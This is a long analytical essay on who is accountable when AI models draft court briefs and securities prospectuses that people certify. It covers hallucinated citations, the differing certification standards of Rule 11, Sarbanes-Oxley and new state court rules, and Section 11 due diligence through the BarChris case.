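# Accountability for AI-drafted documents that people certify as accurate

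## What a certification is for, and what changes when a model writes the draft

A company that wants to sell securities to the US public first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The main part of that statement, the prospectus, describes the company's business, accounts and risks to potential buyers. A party to a lawsuit files briefs, which present facts and legal arguments to a judge, and witnesses give sworn statements. Somebody signs each of these documents, and the signature certifies that the document is accurate or that the signer checked it properly. This certification is either written in the document or implied by law. AI models now draft many such documents, which raises the practical question of how much checking a human must do before a reader can rely on the signature.

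Signature requirements exist because readers can't easily check a document themselves. An investor cannot open a company's ledgers or ring its customers, and if investors could, thousands of them would repeat work that someone close to the facts could do once for everyone. The signature identifies that person and gives them a reason to take care, because they can lose money or a professional licence over an error. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, for instance, lets buyers sue the signers of a false registration statement, and Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge punish a lawyer who files a paper without a reasonable inquiry.

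This applies even to court briefs. The other side has every motive to find mistakes in them, but its checking is slow and costs money. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that when filers do not verify their citations, the work moves to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, who are worse placed to do it. In a January ruling reported in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote that invented cases waste the time and money of the opponent and the court, and may damage the judges whose names appear on opinions they never gave.

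This reasoning does not depend on who or what wrote the words. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough, could not explain where the cases came from, and denied that anyone had used generative AI on that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court never settled how the citations got there. It struck them without needing to know, referred her to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify what they file, whether or not they use AI.

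### Who drafts, who reviews and who signs

Many people help prepare a prospectus. In the traditional process that KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, describes, the company's own lawyers and its outside counsel handle legal compliance, while the finance team compiles the accounts with support from independent auditors. The underwriter, the investment bank that buys or places the securities, brings its own lawyers, who question managers and ask for documents supporting each factual claim. Outside counsel usually keeps the master draft, and the whole group reviews it page by page in long meetings. The company, its chief executive, its senior finance and accounting officers and a majority of its directors then sign the registration statement. The auditors sign their own report on the accounts. Underwriters do not sign the registration statement, but buyers can sue them over it too. The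 document can be very long. The AI company Anthropic spent 90 pages on risks alone in its 2026 filing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

A smaller hierarchy produces a legal brief. In a law firm, a junior lawyer typically reads the cases and writes a first draft, and a senior lawyer reworks the argument. Someone then does a "cite check", opening each case to confirm that it exists and that the cited page and quotation are correct. The lawyer responsible for the matter signs the brief. In a small practice, one person may do all of this, as people who represent themselves always do.

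### How drafting and checking came apart

Until recently, the people who drafted a document did part of the checking as they wrote, though nobody called it checking. What follows is inference from how the work was organised, and no experiment supports it.

To write the sentence in a prospectus that states how much the company owes under a bank loan, a junior lawyer had to find the loan agreement. The agreement also contains the repayment date, the covenants (promises to the lender, for example to keep a minimum amount of cash) and the events that allow the lender to demand its money back. The lawyer might misread the figure, but they could say where it came from, and they had seen the covenants while looking for it. If they could not find a fact, they left square brackets in the draft, so everyone at the next meeting could see that it was missing.

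A model can produce the same sentence before anyone has opened the agreement. The sentence may well be right, but a reader of the draft cannot tell whether the model copied a figure from the agreement or made it up to fit, because copied and invented figures appear in the same finished prose, without brackets. The signer and everyone else on the team may be seeing the facts for the first time.

Signers have always relied on other people's reading. Before AI drafting, a chief executive did not open the loan agreement either, but had a colleague who had opened it and could answer questions about it. When a model writes the draft, there may be no such colleague. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from the legal software company Clio, argues that lawyers already have a duty to supervise whatever produces work in their name, and that this covers AI just as it covers typists and junior associates.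 That seems correct about the lawyer's duty, but the comparison is less convincing as a description of the work being supervised, because a typist adds no facts and a junior associate who cites a case has normally opened it.

Documents drafted by hand also contained errors. Lawyers copied citations from earlier briefs and risk factors from other companies' prospectuses. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a federal case from 2009, and their checking software found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models were available. Drafting by hand removed only some errors, so it is hard to say how much protection has been lost.

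The tool also affects how far the two jobs separate. Software that searches a company's documents and links each sentence to its source shows the checker where to find the evidence, but somebody still has to read it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool on Westlaw, a commercial legal database, without confirming them.

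Another informal check that seems to be weakening is the lawyer's own memory. Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft the same 92 legal documents. The GPT-3.5 models mostly relied on landmark decisions, and the median decision they cited had been cited more than 500 times in the case law. For one of the later GPT-4o models the median was 105, and newer models also put more citations into each document. An experienced lawyer will notice if a draft gets a landmark case wrong, but has to look up an obscure one.

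### How much of the drafting models now do

In January 2025, David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said that AI could complete 95% of a Form S-1, the usual registration statement for an initial public offering, in a few minutes. The same work used to take six people two weeks. "The last 5% now matters because the rest is now a commodity," he added (Confino, 2025, *Goldman Sachs CEO says that AI can draft 95% of an IPO*).

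Six people working for two weeks is about sixty person-days. If even a quarter of that time went on finding and reading source documents, having a model write the draft removes fifteen days of contact with the evidence, unless people spend that time deliberately checking the draft. Solomon's percentage is presumably a share of the text or the labour. It cannot be a share of the risk, since a wrong debt figure in the "commodity" part misleads an investor just as much as one in the last 5%. Confino's account also gives no figure for errors in the draft.

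There is little evidence of AI actually being used to draft offering documents. Rahul Chakkara's forum post *An interesting quote from the Goldman Sachs on their use of AI*, which appears to reproduce a press report of the same speech, reports that Goldman was already using AI to help draft public filings. KPMG recommends generative AI for drafting the S-1, but it also sells advice on going public. For annual reports, *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Chiu, which raises the concern that companies may use generative AI to write the narrative sections, and that readers could then be wrong about who wrote the text and how reliable it is. This concern does not measure how often companies use AI this way.

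The evidence from law firms is clearer. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. That figure covers all tasks, not just filings.

### Four kinds of error

An *invented source* is one that does not exist. In one Nevada case that Liu and colleagues collected, a plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a real decision. They also describe a similar error, in which a citation combines the name of one decision with the reference number of another. Invented sources are the best-known form of hallucination, the term for false content that a model produces as if it were true. They are also the easiest form to catch, because a search of a case database will usually expose them.

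A *false quotation* attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. For example, a plaintiff in Colorado cited the Supreme Court decision *Chambers v. NASCO* as the source of a quotation about courts' power to police themselves, but the quoted sentence does not appear in the decision.

*Misrepresented authority* means citing a real source for something it does not say, whether or not the text quotes it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, so the filing still misrepresented authority. Only a person or tool that checks the claim against the cited decision will find this kind of error.

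An *omission* leaves out something the reader needed, and it can occur even when every sentence in the draft is true. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model that says yes can cite a real rule, but the next part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Hicks lists similar cases, in which models drop strong arguments from a client's earlier filings or rely on a decision without mentioning that a later court set it aside. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had warned the ABA Journal (2024) about output that omits "key context". Checking the draft line by line does not help much because the missing fact is not in the draft, so the checker needs to know the case or the company.

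The same four kinds occur in a prospectus. The prospectus examples below are illustrations, not reported cases.

| Kind of error | In a court brief | In a prospectus | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A case that no court decided | A market study that nobody published | Searching for the source |
| False quotation | Words that are not in the opinion | Words that are not in the contract | Comparing the text with the source |
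| Misrepresented authority | A real case that does not support the point | A real study of a different market | Reading the source against the claim |
| Omission | An exception or a later reversal | A covenant the company is about to breach | Knowing what should be there |

Real filings mix these kinds of error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, one lawyer used ChatGPT to research the opposition to a motion to dismiss, and a colleague signed and filed the opposition without checking the cases it cited. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations in the case.

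### What the court counts cover

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began the database in April 2025. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives an early total of 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025. The database had 1,455 entries on May 17, 2026. In October, Demir cited 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. By November 23 the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

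Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed, and he calls including them a judgment call. An entry need not involve a lawyer or a punishment. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reviewed the 1,492 US entries on October 12 and counted 885 with self-represented litigants and 587 with lawyers. Of the 587 entries with lawyers, only 116 were flagged for a professional sanction, and 466 listed the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified".

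The database excludes errors that nobody noticed and errors that the parties resolved before a judge wrote about them. It also excludes most omissions, because an omission is not hallucinated content. It covers courts and tribunals, so it has nothing on prospectuses.

This makes it a poor guide to how often AI-drafted filings go wrong. Clio compared about 955 US entries with the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 and calculated one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. That rate is reassuring about the courts' workload as a whole, but the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only hallucinations that a court caught and Charlotin then found. The rate among AI-drafted filings must therefore be higher than one in 41,000, but we can't calculate how much higher from these figures.

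The number of cases has fallen in recent quarters. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The last figure covers less than eight weeks and will probably grow as more decisions come to light, but the fall of almost a fifth between the first quarter and the third looks real, and it makes the steady growth that Liu and colleagues reported in June out of date. Charlotin mostly credits better models, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but in 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir cites, about 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. If models now invent fewer cases but misdescribe real ones just as often, courts will catch fewer errors per filing, and the number of recorded cases will fall faster than the number of errors.

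## Working out what the signature promises

Whether a signer is responsible for an error depends on what the signature promised, and US law attaches quite different promises to documents that look alike. Some signers promise only that they know of no falsehood, while others promise that they made inquiries or that the content is correct. A company selling securities to the public is liable for material errors in its registration statement even if it was careful. An error is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

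Suppose a lawyer receives an AI-drafted brief with forty quotations from court decisions. She opens every decision and compares each quotation with the original. The model has added a sentence to one quotation that the judge never wrote, but she misses it and signs. Similarly, an executive might sign a company document after staff check its quotations from contracts just as carefully and also miss an error.

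| Promise | Where it appears | Has the careful signer broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| No known falsehood | Officers' certifications of company reports; declarations under penalty of perjury | No |
| Belief after reasonable inquiry | Rule 11 in the federal trial courts | Almost certainly not |
| Accurate content, or a completed check | Florida's court rule; a Texas proposal | In Florida, yes; in Texas, probably |
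| Strict liability | The issuing company's registration statement | The company is liable if the error is material |

### No known falsehood

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed it and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. The executive in the example did not know about the false quotation, so the second statement is true.

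Section 302 also includes a promise about process. The officers certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, that they designed the controls so that material information reaches the officers, and that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work. An officer who had a model draft the report and assigned nobody to check it could break this promise without knowing of any errors.

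The officers also certify under Section 906 that the report "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's finances. This certification does not mention knowledge, but the criminal penalty applies only to an officer who certifies "knowing" that the report does not meet the section's requirements.

Sworn statements have the same gap between what the signer declares and what counts as an offence. Under 28 U.S.C. 1746, a witness in a federal case can sign a written declaration instead of swearing an oath before a notary. The standard form is "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct." State forms use similar wording. The Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee's *SCAC Meeting Agenda* (2026) includes a draft form for tenants whose landlords have locked them out, in which the tenant declares that "everything in this request is true and correct". The federal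 perjury statute covers only material statements that the signer "does not believe to be true", so an honest mistake is not perjury, even though a reader would take the declaration as a guarantee.

Ignorance does not always protect a signer. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court set out the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a person who believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. The doctrine does not cover an officer who never wonders whether the draft is accurate.

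AI drafting can weaken this kind of promise even when its wording stays the same. A junior lawyer reading a loan agreement to draft a document might notice a coming breach and warn the chief executive, who could then no longer honestly sign the certification. If an AI does the drafting and nobody reads the agreement, the chief executive can still sign honestly, but the certification gives the investor less assurance.

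### Belief after reasonable inquiry

Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure adds a duty to look. A lawyer or self-represented party who presents a paper to a federal trial court certifies four things "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", and must have formed that belief "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The four things are:

1. The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
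2. Its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.
3. Its factual contentions "have evidentiary support" or, if the signer specifically says so, will probably have it after further investigation.
4. Its denials of the other side's facts fit the evidence or, if the signer specifically says so, reasonably rest on belief or a lack of information.

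This is a negligence standard, under which a signer is at fault only for taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and honest belief is not enough to meet it. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), a publisher accused a rival of copying errors the publisher had planted in its own directories. The judge's law clerk spent an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten entries at issue contained no error. The Supreme Court held that Rule 11 requires a signer's inquiry to be objectively reasonable, even when the signer is a client rather than a lawyer.

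The lawyer who compared all forty quotations would almost certainly meet that standard. Amarsingh, a Maryland-licensed lawyer, by contrast, asked ChatGPT for a case to support an argument and did not compare the quotations it gave her with any real text. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five other states, called her conduct reckless because of her "complete failure" to confirm that the cases existed and supported her points. That reasoning does not apply to someone who read the cases and missed a sentence.

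The careful lawyer can still breach Rule 11 later, because presenting a paper under the rule includes "later advocating it". If her opponent points out the false quotation and she keeps relying on it, her belief is no longer reasonable.

Rule 11(b) also doesn't mention citations or quotations in any of its four items. To apply it to invented authority, a judge has to conclude that the legal contention resting on that authority was unwarranted. This is easy when the brief relies on little else. A tracker of AI court orders from the law firm Ropes & Gray includes *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending* (2025), in which a Colorado magistrate judge found that self-represented plaintiffs had violated Rule 11 with "fabricated legal authority", although they argued that they had acted in good faith. The conclusion is harder to reach when one false quotation appears in an argument that several real decisions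 support, because the argument is still warranted.

### Accurate content, or a completed check

Some state courts have started to close that gap by requiring promises that do not depend on the signer's belief. The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* took effect on June 15, 2026. Until then, signers in Florida's courts represented that they had read the document, that to the best of their knowledge, information and belief there were good grounds for it, and that its purpose was not delay. The court added a fourth representation, that the legal authorities identified in the document "exist and are accurately cited".

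Only the representation about good grounds is limited to the signer's belief, and the new one is an unqualified statement of fact. The three older items closely follow the pre-1983 wording of federal Rule 11, which did not yet mention an inquiry. Florida's text has therefore gone from requiring honest belief to requiring accuracy, without ever requiring reasonable inquiry.

Under this wording, the careful lawyer has made a false representation, because the decision exists but she has not cited it accurately. She could argue that "cited" refers only to the case's name and reference number, not the words she quotes from it. That reading seems too narrow for a rule that the court adopted to promote the "accuracy and integrity" of filings, though the word leaves some room for dispute. The judge "may" impose sanctions for the breach after hearing from her, but does not have to, and can consider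 her care when deciding.

Texas has proposed a broader promise. An advisory committee had memos on hallucinated citations before it in January and May, and on June 26 the court published the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). The main changes are these:

| | Old Rule 13 | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The signer has "read" the paper | The signer "reviewed the filing" |
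| Accuracy | No promise | The signer "verified its accuracy" |
| Grounds | The signer believes, after reasonable inquiry, that the paper does not combine groundlessness with bad faith or harassment | The signer believes, after reasonable inquiry, that none of the three applies |
| Sanctions | The judge "shall" impose them for a breach, but only for good cause | The judge "may" impose them, and must keep them proportionate |

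Under the old text, a lawyer who filed invented cases through carelessness alone might well have broken no promise. A paper breached the rule only if it had no basis in law or fact and the signer also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. Judges also had to presume good faith. The proposal keeps that presumption, but the presumption does little for a signer who has wrongly stated that the filing is accurate, because good faith is not part of that statement. In exchange, the proposal gives judges more freedom to impose a light penalty or none.

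What "verified" means for the careful lawyer is less clear. In ordinary English, nobody can verify that a fake quotation is genuine, so on that reading she is in breach. On a looser reading, verifying means carrying out a check, which she did. The first reading fits the text better, because the signer represents having verified a result, namely that "the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". But the Supreme Court of Texas, in its official comment, describes the change as reinforcing the obligation to verify, which sounds more like a duty to carry out the check.

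The promise of accuracy also covers the whole filing, including facts the signer cannot yet check, which could cause trouble. A lawyer who sues over a car crash usually starts from the client's account and cannot confirm it until the other side hands over its evidence. Rule 11 allows for this in its third item. The Texas comment excludes disputes about how to interpret or apply existing authorities, but has no similar exclusion for unconfirmed facts.

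The June wording may not be final. The court expected the amendments to take effect on October 1 but said it might change them in response to comments. As of September 4, the Supreme Court of Texas' *Rules Advisories* listed only the preliminary approval, and none of the later orders that the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) released through September 22 deals with Rule 13.

Other courts instead ask the signer to promise that a check took place. In November, the Tenth Circuit announced that, from the start of 2027, lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). In Pennsylvania, a committee that advises the state Supreme Court has proposed that filers "thoroughly review" any AI-generated content, including summaries of legal principles,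 and certify that they have done so. The public had until November 24 to comment, after which the committee could revise its proposal or send it to the justices for a vote (Altoona Mirror, 2026, *State may require court filers to verify AI citations*).

The careful lawyer could truthfully sign the Pennsylvania certificate because her review was thorough, though not perfect. A lawyer who checked nothing could not truthfully sign it, even if every quotation happened to be right. In Florida, the careful lawyer's statement about the citations would be false, while the same statement from a lawyer who checked nothing would be true if the citations happened to be right.

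### Strict liability

The issuing company has the fewest defences. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement "contained an untrue statement of a material fact" or left out a material fact that it needed to include. The section allows a defence based on care, but only for defendants "other than the issuer". In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the issuer's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

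Suppose a prospectus quotes a contract clause committing the company's largest customer to five more years of purchases, but a model invented the clause. The company is liable to share buyers who lost money because of it, even if its staff compared every quotation with the contracts and missed this one. The company can defend itself by arguing that a buyer knew the truth or that something else caused the share price to fall, but not by showing that it was careful. The underwriters and the directors who signed the prospectus can avoid liability through the due diligence defence if they investigated reasonably and reasonably believed the statement.

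Florida's rule for court papers is stricter than Section 11 in one respect, because it has no exception for citations that make no difference to the case. The signer represents that all the identified authorities are accurately cited. Under Section 11, if the invented words had concerned the address for sending notices under the contract, no reasonable investor would have cared and the company would owe nothing.

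### Lack of intent as a defence

Courts have also moved towards stricter responsibility without rewriting their rules. In July 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals published the state's first opinion on AI hallucinations in filings. Jeffrey Kotchka, who represented himself in a dispute over his mother's estate, used generative AI to write his opening brief. Six of its eight citations were defective. Two of the cases did not exist, and the other errors included wrong page numbers and rules not found in the cited cases. He told the court he had not meant to deceive anyone.

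The court held that this was no defence. Small (2026) reports in *AZ Court of Appeals* that Judge Brian Furuya called filing hallucinated citations unjustifiable whether "intentional or unintentional", and wrote that accepting lack of ill intent as a defence would "legitimize reckless indifference to the truth". The judges could have fined Kotchka or held him in contempt, but because he was not a lawyer and said he had not meant to deceive anyone, they ordered him to pay only the part of his sister's legal fees that the bad citations had caused.

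Some of the opinion's language, such as the flat statement that "citing a hallucinated case in a legal filing is sanctionable conduct", would cover a careful lawyer too. But Kotchka admitted that he had done nothing to check his citations, so the court did not have to decide what happens to someone who checked them all and missed one. "Reckless indifference" poorly describes that person. The ruling clearly rejects good intentions as an excuse for not checking, but it would be a stretch to say it imposes strict liability.

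### Whether signers should promise accuracy

The practical case for stricter wording is that judges can enforce it easily. A judge can check whether a quotation is accurate just by opening the cited decision, whereas deciding whether an inquiry was reasonable requires evidence of how the lawyer worked, most of which the lawyer holds.

A promise of accuracy is also closer to what readers need. An opponent deciding whether to rely on a quotation wants to know whether it is real, and learns little from the signer's sincere belief that it is. If signers promise only that a document contains nothing they know to be false, they can even benefit from not checking it, because they can no longer deny knowing about any errors they find.

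Another advantage of Florida's and Texas's wording is that it applies to every filing, so nobody has to define AI or prove that a filer used it. The Florida court wanted one statewide rule to replace local courts' varied orders on AI disclosure and certification. Even Ambrogi, who sees no need for any new rules, complains in Bloomberg Law's *AI Use in Law Practice Needs Common Sense, Not More Court Rules* of a "Babel-like approach" in which individual courts adopt their own.

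Critics say such wording is redundant, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Judges have used existing rules to punish filers for citing invented cases since *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. The law firm Baker Botts reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, said in June 2026 that her division plans no standing orders on AI, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions. The Florida court itself wrote that its new sanctions clause was not meant to change or comment on judges' existing authority.

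The other objection is that strict wording punishes honest error. Suppose, for illustration, that after careful checking each of the forty quotations in a brief still has a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%, so even a very good checker who promises accuracy in every brief would regularly break the promise. If judges then excuse most of these breaches, readers will learn to treat the promise as a formality.

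These two objections are in tension. Rule 11 already covers filers who check nothing, at least when their arguments depend on the invented authority, so stricter wording is redundant for the worst offenders. The people it newly puts in breach are mostly careful signers who missed something, along with careless ones whose false quotations appeared in otherwise sound arguments.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Anyone can check whether a case exists, or whether it contains the quoted words, by comparing two texts, and checking again takes little effort. It seems fair to ask for a firm promise on those points, provided that judges keep their discretion over the penalty. Whether a decision supports a proposition is often a matter of judgment, and the signer can't verify many of the facts in a complaint when the case begins. For these, a signer can honestly promise about as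 much as belief after reasonable inquiry. The Texas court partly draws this line by excluding disputes about interpretation from its rule, and it could go further by limiting the promise of accuracy to citations, quotations and holdings.

### Where the federal rules stand

In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, Florida, asked the judiciary's rules committee on May 29 to add Florida's words to Rule 11. Signers would then certify a fifth item, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". She wanted to address generative AI and to prevent more standing orders from individual judges who see a gap in the rule.

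Barksdale's wording is almost identical to Florida's, but it would come under Rule 11's opening clause, so the signer would certify accurate citation only to the best of their knowledge and belief after a reasonable inquiry. A careful lawyer who still missed an inaccurate citation would be in breach in a Florida state court but not in a federal court. The change is more modest than it looks, because it would close the gap for stray false quotations while still protecting lawyers who make honest mistakes.

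The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which considers such suggestions, was due to meet on October 21, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Advisory Committee on Civil Rules meeting*. It is unclear whether the committee took up this one or what it did with it. The federal amendments now open for public comment until February 15, 2027 would not change Civil Rule 11. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules* (2026) lists only Civil Rules 5, 5.2, 6 and 55.

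Federal rulemakers have been slow to act on AI. Overley (2026) reports in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that in May the advisers on the rules of evidence, which govern what a court may consider as proof, agreed to postpone action while they studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes the wider delay to worries about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Barksdale's item avoids the problem of definition because it does not mention AI. But federal amendments usually take effect more than two years after publication, so even if the committee published hers for comment in August 2027, it would probably not bind signers before December 2029.

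## Investigating an AI-drafted prospectus under Section 11

When buyers sue over a registration statement, the issuing company is strictly liable, but every other defendant can use the due diligence defence. That defence depends largely on what counts as a reasonable investigation. The law on this question comes from a few lines of statute, a short SEC rule and a small number of court rulings. Rulings are rare because most of these lawsuits settle before a judge decides the point. No court appears to have ruled yet on a registration statement drafted by an AI model, so any account of how the defence would apply to one is inference from the statute and older cases.

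### Who can sue, and who has to answer

The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets anyone who acquired the security sue if the registration statement contained a material error or omission when it took effect. Buyers do not have to show that anyone was careless, and usually do not have to show that the error influenced them. However, someone who buys after the company has published an earnings statement covering at least twelve months from the effective date must prove reliance on the registration statement, though they can do so without having read it. Every buyer must sue within a year of when they discovered the error, or should have, and within three years of the offering.

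Buyers can sue:

1. Everyone who signed the registration statement, which includes the company, its chief executive and its senior finance officers.
2. Every director in office when the company filed it, including those who did not sign.
3. Anyone who let the company name them in it as a future director.
4. Accountants, engineers, appraisers and other professionals who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified part of it, for that part only.
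5. Every underwriter.

Section 11's list of people a buyer can sue does not include the lawyers who write the prospectus or the makers of the software they use. A buyer can sue a drafting lawyer under Section 11 only if the lawyer also holds one of the listed roles.

Once buyers prove a material error, each defendant must prove their own defence, so a director who checked carefully but cannot show it can still be held liable. The company cannot use careful checking as a defence, which seems fair, since it controls the records and usually receives the buyers' money. It therefore gains nothing by blaming its model or showing that its staff reviewed the model's work carefully.

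A director who learns before the effective date that nobody has checked a draft can also avoid liability by resigning, or taking the legal steps towards resigning, and telling the SEC and the company in writing that they will not be responsible for that part.

### How much each person must check

The statute requires less checking of an expertised portion, meaning a part made on the authority of a named expert who consented. The audited accounts are the usual example.

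| Part of the registration statement | What a defendant must prove |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text, such as the description of the business | After a reasonable investigation, they had reasonable ground to believe, and did believe, that it was true and complete |
| Someone else's expertised portion | They had no reasonable ground to believe, and did not believe, that it was untrue or misreported the expert |
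| The defendant's own expertised portion | The same as for ordinary text, or that the registration statement misreported their work |
| Statements by officials, or extracts from official documents | The same as for someone else's expertised portion |

A director can accept the audited accounts without investigating them, unless there is reason to doubt them. But the parts of a prospectus that people are most likely to have a model draft, such as the business description and risk factors, are nearly all ordinary text, which every defendant must investigate.

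The statute measures reasonableness by what "a prudent man in the management of his own property" would do. In Rule 176, the SEC (2014) lists eight circumstances that bear on the answer:

- the type of company
- the type of security
- the type of person
- the office held, if the person is an officer
- any other relationship with the company, if the person is a director
- whether the person reasonably relied on officers, staff or others whose jobs should have made them familiar with the facts in question
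- for an underwriter, the type of underwriting, its role and the information available about the company
- for a document incorporated by reference, whether the person was responsible for it when the company first filed it

None of this establishes how many sentences a finance chief should trace to their sources. The most useful guide is Escott v. BarChris, a Section 11 case about a company that built bowling alleys.

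### BarChris and the copied prospectus

BarChris built bowling alleys and was constantly short of cash, because it paid for construction long before its customers paid for the finished alleys. In May 1961 it sold debentures, a form of corporate debt, to the public. Seventeen months later it filed for bankruptcy, and more than sixty buyers eventually joined a suit under Section 11.

In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968), Judge McLean found many errors in the prospectus. It reported $6.9 million in unfilled orders when the correct figure was $2.4 million. It overstated sales for the first quarter of 1961 by about $520,000 and omitted more than $386,000 in loans the company owed its officers. It also failed to disclose that the company would use more than $1.1 million of the proceeds mainly to pay old debts.

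McLean decided that some of the errors were not material. The prospectus gave 1960 earnings as 75 cents a share when they were about 65 cents, but earnings had still roughly doubled in a year, so he concluded that buyers attracted by the company's growth would not have cared. He decided that the errors in the 1960 balance sheet were material, because they made current assets look like 1.9 times current liabilities when the true ratio was about 1.6.

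He then went through the defendants one at a time. These were the company's officers and the two outside directors who had no other connection with it:

| Defendant | What they did | Why the defence failed |
|---|---|---|
| Russo, in effect the chief executive | Dealt with the lenders and listed the jobs in the backlog | He knew the true facts |
| Vitolo and Pugliese, the founders | May never have read the prospectus | They knew cash was short and that the company owed them money |
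| Kircher, the treasurer | Helped prepare the prospectus and understood it | He knew the true facts and could not blame the lawyers and auditors |
| Trilling, the controller | Supplied the figures he was asked for | He knew of some errors and investigated nothing |
| Birnbaum, the in-house lawyer | Kept the minutes and examined contracts | He left the unaudited parts to others |
| Auslander, a banker | Made general credit inquiries before joining the board, and glanced at a draft | He never checked any statement in the prospectus |
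| Rose, an engineer | Asked three brokers about the company and read a draft for about ten minutes | He took the officers' word that it was correct |

Auslander had signed one signature page without realising it belonged to a registration statement. He and Rose had been directors for only a month, and both honestly believed the document. McLean held that new directors have the same duty as old ones, and that a director's liability does not depend on whether they read or understood what they signed. Birnbaum, Auslander and Rose did establish a defence for the audited 1960 figures, because they had no reason to doubt the auditors.

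Grant, a partner in the company's outside law firm and a director of the company, was the defendant whose position was closest to that of someone reviewing an AI draft today. He wrote the registration statement. The buyers sued him as a director and signer, but McLean expected more investigation from him than from directors who had no part in the writing. Grant had copied large parts of the text from earlier prospectuses, which McLean called "a scissors and paste-pot job". Passages that were accurate in January were wrong by May, when the company's finances had deteriorated.

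McLean accepted that Grant was honest and that the officers had misled him. But Grant had failed to check much that he could have. He never read the company's agreements with its main lender, which made the company liable for 100% of certain debts, not 25%. He never asked to see the contracts behind the backlog. When Kircher told him that some committee meetings had been routine and needed no written minutes, he did not ask for Kircher's notes, which recorded discussions of customers who weren't paying. The prospectus also misstated the fees that Grant's own firm had received, because an $8,711 payment had not arrived and he had not checked with his bookkeeper.

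Grant argued that the buyers were in effect asking a lawyer to audit his client. McLean replied that an audit would be too much to ask, but it was reasonable to require "a check of matters easily verifiable". He wrote that the way to prevent mistakes is to test what people say against the original written record.

### Why management's word was not enough

The lead underwriter, Drexel, did more than most of the directors. Its partner Coleman studied the industry and attended three long meetings on the draft. He and Drexel's lawyer, Ballard, asked good questions. Ballard insisted that the backlog figure be "hard and fast", and the company's side agreed. They asked whether BarChris might have to take back alleys from customers who defaulted, whether it operated any alleys itself and whether officers had lent it money. Kircher gave reassuring answers to all of them.

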